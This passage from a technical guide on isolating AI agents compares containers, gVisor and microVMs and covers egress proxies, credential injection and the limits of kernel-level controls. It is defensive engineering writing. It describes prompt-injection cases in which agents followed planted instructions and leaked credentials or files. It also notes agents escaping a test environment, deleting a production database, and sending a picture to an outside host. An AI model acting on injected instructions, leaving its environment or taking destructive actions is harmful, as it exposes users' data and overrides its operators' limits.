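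This second move probably exposes more than the first, because local MCP servers are often third-party code and the virtual machine no longer limits what they can read. An administrator who approves one is trusting its author with the user's account. Anthropic's separate sandbox program can wrap a server in a process sandbox, which restores some of the protection for servers that need only a few files.

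The sandbox deliberately gives the agent access to the selected folder. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option lets an agent add records without removing any. Anthropic warns that software enforcing such limits must resolve symbolic links before checking whether a path is allowed, as Landlock does.

### Configuration that takes effect before trust

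A boundary also has to be in place before the agent reads anything. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that could let code run before the user had answered. In all three, Claude Code processed input from a folder the user had not yet trusted. In the most direct case, it read a project's settings while starting up, so opening a stranger's repository could run a command chosen by its author.

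Anthropic fixed all three by not processing project configuration until the user has accepted the prompt. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections like requests from the internet.

Sandboxing the agent's commands doesn't prevent this kind of flaw, because the flaw is in the harness, which runs outside the sandbox. Running the whole agent in a virtual machine would limit the damage to whatever the machine can reach. The maintenance agent has nobody to answer a trust prompt, so its harness should read its settings from a directory outside the repository and ignore any configuration in the repository.

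### One system call behind three barriers

Suppose one of the maintenance agent's tests opens `/work/repo/settings.json`. The test makes the same `openat` call in any sandbox, but the software that handles the call depends on the type of sandbox.

When a process in a container makes a system call to open a file, the call goes to the host's kernel. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, looks up the path in the container's mount namespace, checks the permissions and opens the file. The same kernel serves the host and every other container, so if it has a bug that the process can trigger, an attacker may gain control of them all. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute published a benchmark in which language models escaped from containers that had known weaknesses.

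gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. It intercepts the call and passes it to a component called the Sentry, an ordinary process, written in the programming language Go, that reimplements much of Linux. The Sentry works out which file the path means and whether the program may open it. If it needs something from the host, it makes one of a limited set of system calls to the real kernel. As *How Google Agent Substrate Works*, from the software company Solo.io, explains, an attacker who takes over the Sentry is still in an ordinary process and not in the host's kernel. Getting further would take another flaw, in the small part of the host that the Sentry can reach.

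A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. When a program inside it makes a call to open a file, that kernel looks up the path, checks the permissions and opens the file. If the information it needs is already in the microVM's memory, the host isn't involved. Otherwise, the kernel requests the information from a virtual disk. The processor then switches from the microVM to the hypervisor, which passes the request to a program on the host that imitates the disk and reads the data from real storage. To reach the host, an attacker who takes over the microVM's kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the imitated devices. Firecracker, the open-source program that AWS uses for its microVMs, imitates only five devices.

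Kata Containers uses the same kind of barrier, but its purpose is to let container management tools start each container inside a virtual machine. It can run that machine with various programs, commonly Cloud Hypervisor, which is fairly small, or QEMU, which supports far more hardware.

All three designs have a trusted computing base, but its size differs. A container depends on the whole Linux kernel, which is far larger than the operating system Anderson thought too big to verify in 1972. A hypervisor is easier to examine. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi), an AWS engineer describes work on formally verifying the hypervisor beneath the company's cloud servers, which means proving mathematically that it behaves as specified. Such a proof supports the claim that one virtual machine can't enter another, but it doesn't show that an operator has mounted the right folders.

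### Start-up time, memory and speed

The makers of these systems report start-up times that would suit most agents. Firecracker's stated boot time is under 125 milliseconds, and it can create up to 150 microVMs a second on one host. Docker's local sandboxes run on Docker's own virtual machine software and take seconds to start. The cloud version, announced in September 2026, boots in "low hundreds of milliseconds", according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026).

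Google's documentation for GKE Agent Sandbox, which can use gVisor or Kata, gives a typical time of under one second. GKE is Google's service for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. In a separate demonstration, Google Cloud started, used and stopped 1,000 sandboxes on its Cloud Run service with an average latency of 500 milliseconds. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud puts Cloud Run sandboxes into preview*, explains that Cloud Run creates the sandboxes inside instances that are already running, so it doesn't have to start a new server for each one.

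These figures aren't directly comparable, because Firecracker's covers a boot, while the Cloud Run figure also includes running some code and shutting down. Many services keep a pool of sandboxes ready so that a user waits only for the service to assign one, but the waiting sandboxes take up memory. Startup time doesn't matter much to the maintenance agent, whose tests run for minutes, but it does to a service that starts dozens of sandboxes a minute for short calculations.

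The designs differ most in memory use. Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project, measured how many sandboxes fit on one machine when the system can move idle memory to disk (swapping). The last two columns of the table extend its results to 1,000 sandboxes. The final column shows the extra memory as a multiple of one test machine's memory capacity, assuming that memory limited how many sandboxes fit.

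| Type of sandbox | Sandboxes per machine | Machines for 1,000 | Extra memory for 1,000, compared with containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 200 | 5 | None |
| gVisor | 160 | 7 | 1.25 machines' worth |
| Kata with Cloud Hypervisor | 50 | 20 | 15 machines' worth |
| Kata with QEMU | 20 | 50 | 45 machines' worth |

With swapping on, 1,000 gVisor sandboxes fill 6.25 machines and 1,000 containers fill 5, so gVisor needs 25% more memory. Agent Sandbox reports that swapping raised capacity by 66% for containers and 100% for gVisor, which implies that a machine without it would hold about 120 containers or 80 gVisor sandboxes. On those numbers, gVisor would need 50% more memory than containers without swapping.

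Firecracker's reported overhead is under 5 MiB per microVM, or less than 4.9 GiB for 1,000. This counts only the memory used by the Firecracker program, which is why it seems to conflict with the results for Kata. The guest's kernel and everything running on it also need memory. If an operator allots 512 MiB to each guest, 1,000 guests need up to 500 GiB, and Firecracker's overhead is about 1% of that. Operators should therefore plan capacity around the guests' memory, not the advertised overhead.

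A test by Google found a smaller disadvantage for virtual machines. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a 48-processor server held 61 agents in microVMs and 88 under gVisor, so 1,000 agents would need 17 servers or 12. Google raised the gVisor figure to 133 by keeping pools of ready sandboxes, and then to 274 by allocating agents more resources in total than the server had. Those gains come from scheduling and don't measure the overhead of isolation. Google also developed gVisor and sells services built on it. In the two tests, gVisor held 1.4 to 3.2 times as many agents per machine as microVMs, and 8 times as many as Kata with QEMU, so an operator would do better to measure a real workload than to rely on either test.

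Containers, gVisor and microVMs differ in speed because they handle system calls differently. A container adds little work beyond the seccomp filter. gVisor adds work to every call it intercepts, so it slows a program that opens thousands of small files more than one that mostly does arithmetic. In a microVM, most calls stay inside the guest and take about as long as they would on an ordinary machine, but disk and network use is slower.

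In Docker's post, the author built the same website on his computer and inside a Docker sandbox, with no cached results. The build took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the sandbox, a difference he attributes to normal variation between runs. This single pair of builds suggests that a long build need not be slower in a virtual machine, though it can't show that the virtual machine is faster. He also spent half an hour on a dependency that failed because it didn't support the guest's memory page size.

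### What companies have deployed

Anthropic uses a different barrier for each product. In claude.ai, its chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. Because no code runs on the user's machine, the main task is to protect those servers and isolate customers from one another. Skilled attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp for years, so Anthropic concentrated its security review on the newer software it had built around them.

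The large cloud companies are also divided. InfoQ (2026) compared their services in June, when AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs, which run each session in its own Firecracker microVM. Microsoft's Azure used virtual machines based on its Hyper-V hypervisor, Cloudflare used containers, and Google's GKE Agent Sandbox used gVisor. Agent Sandbox also lets customers plug in Kata if they want a virtual machine.

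AWS and Google both added microVM services in autumn 2026. AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on 9 November. A customer adds one line to a workload's configuration, and AWS runs that workload in its own Firecracker microVM at no extra charge. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists the limits. Sandboxes can't use graphics processors directly, and a server can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. On servers whose processor cores each run two threads, customers get half the computing power.

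Cross (2026), in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, explains that the standard mode of Nitro Sandboxes protects the server from the code inside the sandbox. A second, "confidential" mode also protects the code and its data from the server's administrators. It uses attestation, a cryptographic proof of exactly which code is running, and AWS's key service can withhold decryption keys without that proof. This mode addresses a different threat from the rest of this section, an attack by the machine's operator.

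Google was already using its Agent Compute Engine internally when it described the service in October, with a public preview due in the following months. The service runs agents in microVMs on hardware that keeps no permanent copy of their files. ServerNews, citing SiliconANGLE, reports that it can also save a sandbox's state, copy it and return it to an earlier point. That would help an operator recover from a damaged workspace, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

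Docker's post argues that the industry is converging on containers inside virtual machines. The autumn launches fit that pattern, but claude.ai and Modal, a cloud company the post itself lists as using gVisor, don't. Google offers both levels of isolation in CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs security flaws. Customers can run its attack simulations in an operating-system sandbox or an isolated virtual machine, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026).

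### The costs of a stronger barrier

Isolating an agent in a virtual machine can also prevent security staff from monitoring it. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. When corporate customers evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent. The whole virtual machine looks like one process from the host, and the software can't inspect the programs inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring and advises anyone building a similar product to discuss the problem with customers early.

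An operator can reduce this loss by recording events at the boundary. A harness outside the virtual machine can log every tool call and every command it sends in, and a proxy can log network connections. Neither log shows which files a running test opens. The operator needs monitoring software inside the virtual machine to see that, and an agent with administrator rights there could switch it off.

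Stronger isolation can also limit where an agent runs. Most cloud servers are virtual machines, so running a microVM on one requires nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine host others. AWS used to restrict this to customers who rented a whole physical machine. Techzine's *AWS breidt EC2 uit met ondersteuning voor geneste virtualisatie* reports that AWS has extended it to three types of ordinary server. gVisor doesn't need nested virtualization, as Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* points out, so it is easier to add to an existing cloud system.

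gVisor has compatibility problems of its own, because it supports most Linux system calls but not all of them. Perot and Chen had to give some of their containers fixed network addresses, since the usual way of finding one container from another didn't work. They did succeed in running language models on graphics processors inside gVisor, which is something Nitro Sandboxes can't currently offer.

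The strongest reason for caution is that a better barrier may not prevent the most likely failure. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable across its products, and that the flaws appeared in software it built around them. In one case, files left Cowork through a network destination the policy allowed, while the virtual machine worked as intended. In a milder case, one of Perot and Chen's agents couldn't display a screenshot in its chat window, so it uploaded the picture to an image-hosting service and sent the user a link. The picture was harmless, but a confidential one could have left the same way, and replacing gVisor with a microVM would not have prevented that.

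This evidence comes from a few products and doesn't mean that kernel flaws are unimportant. A service that runs code for thousands of strangers gives attackers many chances to exploit one, and a single success could affect every customer on the machine. A company running its own tests on a dedicated build server has less to lose from the same flaw. Spending an afternoon removing credentials from that server would probably help the company more than moving from containers to microVMs.

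### Agents that run no code

An agent that never runs commands may not need a sandbox. A scheduling assistant, for example, might only read a calendar and send invitations through remote services, so the harm it could do passes through connections it is supposed to have. If its account can cancel every meeting in the company, the operator can prevent that by restricting the account's permissions, not by running the agent in a virtual machine. Anthropic similarly observes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data.

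For such agents, permissions in the remote service should come first. Basic isolation is still worthwhile because the harness processes documents and messages from strangers, and a flaw in the software that reads them could let an attacker run code even though the agent has no tool for doing so. Local MCP servers carry a similar risk. Agents also tend to acquire tools over time, and a shell added later would inherit the harness's access. Running the harness in an ordinary container, under an account with few privileges, covers these risks with little effort. A microVM would be hard to justify unless the machine also holds other customers' data.

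### Matching the barrier to the threat

Docker's post proposes matching isolation to how far the operator trusts the code, with ordinary containers for reviewed code, hardened containers for supervised agents and microVMs for autonomous ones. That is a useful starting point, but it doesn't account for what else is on the machine. An unreviewed test is more dangerous on a laptop full of private files than on an empty server that the operator deletes afterwards. Anthropic also considers how well the user can judge what the agent is doing, so it gave developers and office workers different designs.

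For the maintenance agent, the bubblewrap policy is adequate if only employees can change the repository and the tests run on a dedicated server. If the project accepts code from the public, anybody can submit a hostile test, so the tests should move to gVisor or a microVM. The agent runs only a few sandboxes at a time, so memory hardly affects the choice. If the server is a cloud machine without nested virtualization, gVisor is simpler, provided the tests run correctly under it.

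| Workload | Main threat | What to isolate | Suitable barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a laptop, with a developer watching | Mistakes, or instructions hidden in a repository | Each command | Operating-system sandbox |
| Desktop agent for users who can't judge commands | Harmful commands that the user would approve | All code execution, with the loop outside | Virtual machine |
| Unattended coding agent that installs packages and builds containers | Hostile packages, or damage to the host | All code execution, or the whole agent if no limits depend on the harness | MicroVM |
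| Maintenance agent testing employees' code on a dedicated server | Faulty tests, or theft of the tracker token | Tests and MCP server, separately | Operating-system sandbox or container |
| Maintenance agent testing code from the public | Deliberate attacks on the kernel | Tests and MCP server, separately | gVisor or microVM for the tests |
| Service running generated code for many customers | One customer's code reaching another's data | Each customer's session | gVisor or microVM |
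| Generated code that needs a graphics processor | Attacks through the kernel or the graphics driver | Each job | gVisor, or a virtual machine that supports the processor |
| Third-party MCP server on a user's computer | The server reading unrelated files | Each server | Operating-system sandbox or container |
| Agent that only calls remote services | Misuse of its account | The harness | Narrow service permissions and an ordinary container |
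| Work on data that administrators must not see | Someone with control of the host | The workload and its keys | Confidential virtual machine with attestation |

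## Controlling network access and credentials

The maintenance agent's tests can run without network access, but most agents need it. A coding agent downloads packages, a desktop agent fetches web pages, and every harness must connect to a model. An operator who allows these connections has to decide where the traffic may go and how the agent can use a remote service without holding its credentials.

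### Why file limits and network limits need each other

File limits stop a process from reading secrets, and network limits stop it from sending them out, so a mistake in one doesn't necessarily cause a leak if the other still works. Each also protects the other, because a process that can write anywhere on the disk could change the proxy's settings, and one with unrestricted network access could download software to attack the file limits.

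On Linux, filesystem and network limits overlap because programs on the same machine often communicate through Unix sockets, some of which appear as files. If a sandbox exposes the socket of a container manager such as Docker, a process inside can use it to start a new container with full network access. An empty network namespace doesn't prevent this, so the socket file has to stay out of the sandbox's directory tree.

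Docker Sandboxes had a related flaw, published in September 2026 and listed in *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's collection of vulnerability records. A component on the host checked that a socket's path was inside the shared workspace, then used the path again later. In between, code in the sandbox could redirect the path and reach sockets elsewhere on the host. Linux keeps seccomp filters from reading paths because a path could likewise change between the check and its use.

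### A default-deny design

Under default deny, the sandbox can make only the connections that a rule permits. It starts with no direct route out, for example in an empty network namespace, so programs that ignore proxy settings fail to connect. Such programs could get around Codex's first network block on Windows.

The network block has to cover every protocol and stay in place after a restart. Docker Sandboxes sends web traffic through a proxy on the host, permits other TCP connections only where a rule gives the address and port, and blocks UDP and ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*. Stack.watch lists a flaw, published in June 2026, in which Docker Sandboxes applied its ICMP block when it first created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart. A sandbox that persisted through the restart could send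 ICMP messages, and any data hidden in them, to any address.

The sandbox's only remaining route to the network is through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. A program inside the sandbox requests a connection to a named host, and the proxy either opens the connection or refuses. Anthropic links Claude Code's sandbox to its proxy through a Unix socket, and the proxy can prompt the user about a domain that isn't on the allowlist. When an agent runs unattended, nobody can answer the prompt, so its proxy should refuse connections to unlisted domains.

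The list of permitted destinations should contain exact host names where possible. In Docker's rules, `*.example.com` covers every name one level below `example.com`, and `**.example.com` covers names at any depth. Such a pattern is reasonable if one company controls all those names, but on a hosting service that lets customers choose their own subdomains, it would also admit a site newly created by an attacker. Long lists are a problem too. According to @IT, Docker warns that default deny with a long list of exceptions is closer to default allow than it looks.

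Who controls the network list matters as much as what is on it. Docker distributes agent configurations in packages called kits, which can include their own network lists. According to Docker's release notes, before version 0.54.0 (November 2026), a kit's list could replace the account's network policy when a user created a cloud sandbox without specifying network rules. A third party's package should be able to request access to destinations, but the operator's policy should determine whether that access is granted.

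Name lookups need to be limited to the same list. Before connecting to a host by name, a program normally asks the domain name system (DNS) for its numerical address. If nearby servers don't have the answer, the query goes to a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can read whatever the name contains. Code in a sandbox that allows lookups of any name can therefore send data out in the names, even if it can't open any connections.

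OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes an allowlist in Docker Sandboxes that governed web traffic but not DNS. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the official record, gives the affected versions as 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0. The simplest remedy is to give the sandbox no DNS service. Programs then pass a name to the proxy, which looks it up only after finding it on the allowlist. The proxy should also refuse a public name that resolves to an address on the company's internal network, because the name's owner chooses the address.

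The proxy keeps a log outside the sandbox. Logged refusals help an engineer find a missing rule or notice an agent trying something unexpected, though a hostile program could hide the useful entries among thousands of others. Docker logs the first 20 refused UDP destinations on each sandbox network separately and groups the rest. For permitted requests, the log should record the sandbox, the destination, the rule that allowed it, the amount of data, and the name of any credential the proxy added.

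### What a proxy can read

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. A proxy can forward the encrypted bytes without reading them, or decrypt them, inspect the request and encrypt it again.

| Information | Proxy relays encrypted traffic | Proxy decrypts traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Host name and port the program asked for | Yes | Yes |
| Time of the connection and amount of data | Yes | Yes |
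| Operation, such as deleting issue 512 | No | Yes |
| Token or account that the request uses | No | Yes |
| Contents of the request and reply | No | Yes, unless the program encrypted them separately |

A proxy that relays encrypted traffic without decrypting it cannot verify even the host name of a request. A large hosting company may serve thousands of sites from the same machines, and the encrypted request can name a different site from the one the proxy approved. A decrypting proxy can compare the two names and refuse the request if they differ.

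The proxy decrypts traffic by presenting itself to the program as the destination, using a certificate from an authority that the operator has told the sandbox to trust. It then opens its own encrypted connection to the real destination. Because the proxy handles passwords and documents in readable form, it becomes part of the trusted computing base and needs to be protected accordingly. Some programs accept only one particular certificate, so they stop working behind such a proxy. Inspection equipment can also fail to support newer encryption. In November 2026 Docker added a setting for company networks whose firewalls or inspecting proxies stalled on a newer key-exchange method.

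An operator can limit these drawbacks by decrypting traffic only where the proxy has to examine a request or add a credential. But the proxy relays all other requests without examining them, so the list should include very few destinations that it handles this way.

### How credential injection works

In the design so far, the maintenance agent's MCP server holds the tracker token, and anyone who takes over the server can copy the token. Credential injection moves the token outside the sandbox and has the proxy add it to approved requests.

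Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that checks whether a request matches a service declared in the agent's configuration and determines which header to write and what value to put in it. Programs in the sandbox see only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed` instead of the real credential. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announces a similar arrangement for hosted sandboxes, in which code outside the sandbox holds the secrets and each sandbox can have its own network rules.

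With a proxy of this kind, the maintenance agent would create an issue as follows.

1. The MCP server builds the web request with a placeholder in place of the token, and sends it through the proxy's socket.
2. The proxy knows which sandbox uses that socket. It checks the host name and port against that sandbox's list, looks up the address and decrypts the request.
3. It removes every header that could carry a credential, whatever the header contains.
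4. It checks that this sandbox may use the tracker token at this host. If so, it fetches the token from a store on the host and writes it into the request.
5. It opens an encrypted connection, verifies the tracker's certificate and sends the request.
6. It logs the request and returns the tracker's reply. If the reply redirects the MCP server to another host, the new request goes through all the same checks.

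The proxy can check other details of a request, as well as its destination, before adding a key. In the web version of Claude Code, the Git program in the sandbox signs in to a proxy with a limited credential. Anthropic says the proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after checking, for example, whether the agent is pushing changes to the configured branch.

Injection prevents code from copying a credential, but not from using it. Docker Sandboxes, for example, can give the sandbox access to the user's SSH agent, a program that holds private login keys and signs requests with them. Code inside can't read the keys, but @IT points out that it can use them for as long as the sandbox runs. It could log in to any server that accepts one of the keys and that the network rules let it reach.

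The proxy must also restrict where it inserts the secret. Docker has an experimental option, meant for services that expect a key somewhere other than a header, that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to an approved host. This would be unsuitable for the maintenance agent, because if an issue description contained the placeholder, the proxy would replace it with the real token and send that to the tracker. Writing the token only into the authorisation header avoids this.

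Replies can also contain secrets, particularly the new token a service returns when a user signs in. Docker's proxy masks these tokens before they reach the sandbox. Until a fix in 2026, however, the proxy was case-sensitive about host names when deciding whether to mask a reply, but not when routing the request. According to stack.watch, this mismatch could expose the user's real tokens to untrusted code. Every component that handles a host name should first convert it to one standard form.

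The secret store needs protection too. Docker normally uses the operating system's keychain. On a Linux server without one, it falls back to a file that any process with the user's permissions can read. The proxy on a build server should therefore run under its own account.

### Environment variables and short-lived tokens

Many programs expect an API key in an environment variable, which is easy to set and works with almost any tool. But a process normally passes its environment to every program it starts, including a test that doesn't need the key. Environment variables also tend to end up in diagnostic files. In 2025, Docker fixed two such flaws in its desktop software, one that put sensitive system variables in diagnostic logs and another that exposed containers' variables in log files. If the variable contains only a placeholder, these leaks don't expose the real key.

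A token with a short lifetime and few permissions limits the damage after a theft. Evidence from decoy keys suggests that a short lifetime helps against later misuse, while limited permissions are still needed because a thief can act before the token expires. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted working decoy keys in 300 public Docker images, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). In the first round of 100 images, bots first used the AWS keys a median of 51 seconds after publication and had used every one within 15 minutes. A one-hour token would still have been valid. One OpenAI key was used most heavily about a month after the last image went up, when a short-lived token would have expired.

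Narrow permissions made a clearer difference. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model at the owner's expense. The experiment measured what opportunistic bots do with keys in public places, so it is weaker evidence about attackers who target a particular company. Expiry still matters when a theft goes unnoticed. In a November 2026 campaign, an attacker collected more than 50,000 secrets from at least 19,000 machines. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* notes that the stolen secrets remain usable until they expire or their owners revoke them.

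Attackers can do serious damage even with short-lived tokens if those tokens carry broad permissions. The security company BeyondTrust found that flaws in Amazon's software for building agents let attackers run commands in a sandbox and read its temporary AWS credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the attacks did not breach the Firecracker isolation. The harm depended on what the credentials allowed, and BeyondTrust advised giving the sandbox no credentials when its code doesn't need AWS.

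These methods work best together. Injection makes the token harder to steal, narrow permissions limit what code can do through the proxy, and a short lifetime limits the damage from mistakes in either. Claude Cowork combines them by keeping the user's credentials in the host's keychain and giving the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login.

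### Leaks through permitted connections

In the exercise where Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs, the prompt arrived in an email that looked like a colleague's request for help and listed the harmful step among routine setup instructions. All the runs used that one prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks work. Anthropic argues that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions, and that only limits on the environment could have stopped the leak reliably. A default-deny network would have blocked the connection to the outside address, and a file rule could have stopped Claude Code from reading the credentials.

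A list of allowed destinations did not stop the Claude Cowork leak, which an outside researcher reported to Anthropic. The list had to include `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

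Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which decrypts traffic to its service and accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put it inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. That rules out doing the check on the servers, but a proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, could also identify where a request came from. It would be harder for code with administrator rights in the virtual machine to tamper with.

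Docker's injection proxy had a similar weakness. It removed credentials supplied from inside the sandbox only if they matched its own placeholders. According to stack.watch, untrusted code could put another credential in a different header, and some services would then assign the request, with any data in it, to an attacker's account. To prevent this, step 3 in the maintenance agent's sequence removes all such headers.

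Another Docker flaw allowed the proxy to send real credentials to unapproved domains. Docker Sandboxes asks a developer to approve the credentials a third-party kit will use, and records which domains may receive them. On later runs, the software checked that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, but not that the destination was still an approved domain. Endor Labs, which discovered the flaw, explains in *CVE-2026-136998* that a previously approved kit could therefore send a developer's key to an attacker if an update changed the destination, without triggering a new prompt.

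SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) adds that the logs didn't show the proxy attaching a key, so the request looked legitimate. The flaw affected 13 services and first appeared in version 0.43.0. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* reports that the new version enforces the approved destinations separately for API keys and sign-in tokens, and treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing.

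These accounts rest on Endor Labs' research, which demonstrated the flaw with a test Anthropic key. PCQuest notes that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. The software reused an earlier check, a design error that Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against. The proxy should compare the credential and the destination with the approval on every request. The microVM around the agent did not protect the key, because the proxy that released it was outside the microVM.

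In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment through a shared service they were allowed to reach, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

After the Cowork leak, Anthropic stopped treating its list of allowed domains as a simple filter on destinations. Allowing a domain lets an agent use every function reachable through it, including functions the operator doesn't know about. A package registry that an agent needs for downloads may also accept uploads, and a code-hosting site may let anyone publish text. For example, Docker's built-in GitHub setting adds the user's token to requests for six domains, including `gist.github.com`, where people publish snippets of text and code. An agent that only opens issues through GitHub's interface doesn't need access to `gist.github.com`.

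A reviewer should list what each permitted service lets a caller do, especially the functions that accept data, and identify whose account would receive the data. Restricting requests to the operator's token prevents an agent from sending data to an attacker's account, but the agent could still publish data through the operator's account. Preventing that requires narrower token permissions or rules on individual operations.

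### Rules for the maintenance agent

The maintenance agent needs few network connections, and no single component needs all of them. A separate step fetches the code and its dependencies before the agent starts, so neither the agent nor the tests need the repository credentials.

| Component | Permitted destinations | Credential that the proxy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch step, before the agent starts | Code host and the company's package mirror | Read-only token for one repository, sent only to the code host |
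| Test command | None outside its own sandbox | None |
| MCP server | `tracker.example.com`, port 443 | Token that can create issues in one project |
| Harness | The model provider's API | API key with a spending limit |

The proxy runs under its own account, and none of these components can change its rules or read its secrets. It refuses anything outside the table without prompting for approval, and if it stops working, connections fail. It does all name lookups and decrypts all permitted traffic. It also removes any credential that arrives with a request, so a hostile file can't make the harness upload data to somebody else's account with the model provider.

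Each approval pairs one credential with one host, and an engineer has to approve any change to the pair. The tracker token lasts 30 minutes, long enough for a ten-minute test run, and the system that starts the agent revokes the token when the agent's run ends. An operator using Docker's proxy would also have to shorten its cache duration, because the proxy caches a retrieved secret for 55 minutes by default and could keep sending the token after it expires.

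Some trackers don't offer a token that can only create issues. If the narrowest one available can also delete issues and export projects, the MCP server or the proxy has to check each operation.

Log alerts should differ by component. Tests often try to reach the internet for harmless reasons, so a refused connection from the test sandbox is usually routine. The MCP server has only one destination, so an engineer should investigate the first time it tries to connect to any other.

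## What operating-system isolation leaves uncovered

The maintenance agent's MCP server can reach only one host, and the proxy adds the tracker token to its requests. If that token can delete issues as well as create them, even a strong sandbox won't stop a deletion. File rules, network namespaces and virtual machines control what a process can reach, but the operator also needs to control what it can do to issues stored on another company's servers.

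### The semantic gap

The maintenance agent's policy is about issues and projects, while the kernel observes processes, files, sockets and bytes. This mismatch is the semantic gap introduced earlier. The table compares two requests from the MCP server.

| | Opening an issue | Deleting issue 512 |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | `connect`, `write`, `read` | `connect`, `write`, `read` |
| Final destination | `tracker.example.com` | `tracker.example.com` |
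| Data that the kernel carries | Encrypted bytes | Encrypted bytes, probably fewer |
| Request inside the encryption | Create an issue with this title and text | Delete issue 512 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two requests, and the kernel can't read it. The amount of data can help tell them apart, because a deletion request needs no description, but a short bug report might be just as small.

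Monitoring software can sometimes attach to a program's encryption library and read a request before the library encrypts it. A hostile program could avoid this by using its own encryption code. The decrypting proxy is harder to avoid because the sandbox has no other route out. Both must be programmed to interpret the tracker's interface before they can recognise a deletion, so both enforce an application-level limit wherever they run.

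Other programs have the same gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of a web browser. The kernel can restrict which files the browser writes, but the browser itself decides which cookies to send to each site. Browser developers can write rules for cookies because they know what a cookie is. But an agent turns a request in ordinary language into tool calls, with no fixed layer in between where developers could put similar rules.

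### What the kernel cannot judge

The kernel doesn't distinguish between the operations a program requests from a remote service. A program may keep one database connection open all day, and a query that counts customer records travels through it the same way as a query that deletes them.

The kernel also cannot determine whether the arguments passed to a tool are safe. The coding agent Devin had a tool for making a test server reachable from the internet. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a researcher showed that instructions on a web page could lead Devin to publish a server that exposed its entire file system. The tool worked as designed, and the result was harmful only because of which server the agent published.

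The **order of calls** can matter even when each call is harmless. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, describes an agent that is allowed to read an internal service, summarise the results through a model and write a report. Together, these steps can pass confidential data to the report's readers. The maintenance agent might leak data if it reads a private file and then opens a public issue, but not if it opens the issue first. A seccomp filter checks each system call without reference to earlier ones.

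The kernel also can't determine **where the data came from**. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another proposal of this kind, gives the example of an agent that writes a file based on a false statement somebody planted in its memory. The kernel allows this because the agent has permission to write the file. Some operating systems can mark a process after it reads a secret. But an agent usually sends its text to a model on another company's servers, so the mark would have to cover everything the model sends back afterwards.

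**Effects on other machines** are also outside the kernel's control. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database and the backups stored with it. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent deleted them with a single request to the company's cloud provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. On the developer's computer, the deletion was an outgoing web request. Steinder and Franke point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) that no operating system classifies such operations as reversible or irreversible, or requires extra authority for the irreversible ones.

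The kernel can't determine whose instruction an agent is carrying out. It checks permissions using the account a process runs under, but an agent may act on text from many people under that one account. In one attack described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a malicious ticket in the issue tracker Jira led the code editor Cursor to leak secrets from a repository and cloud credentials from the developer's computer. The developer had turned off approval prompts. The kernel allowed the agent to read those files because the developer's account had permission to read them.

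### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

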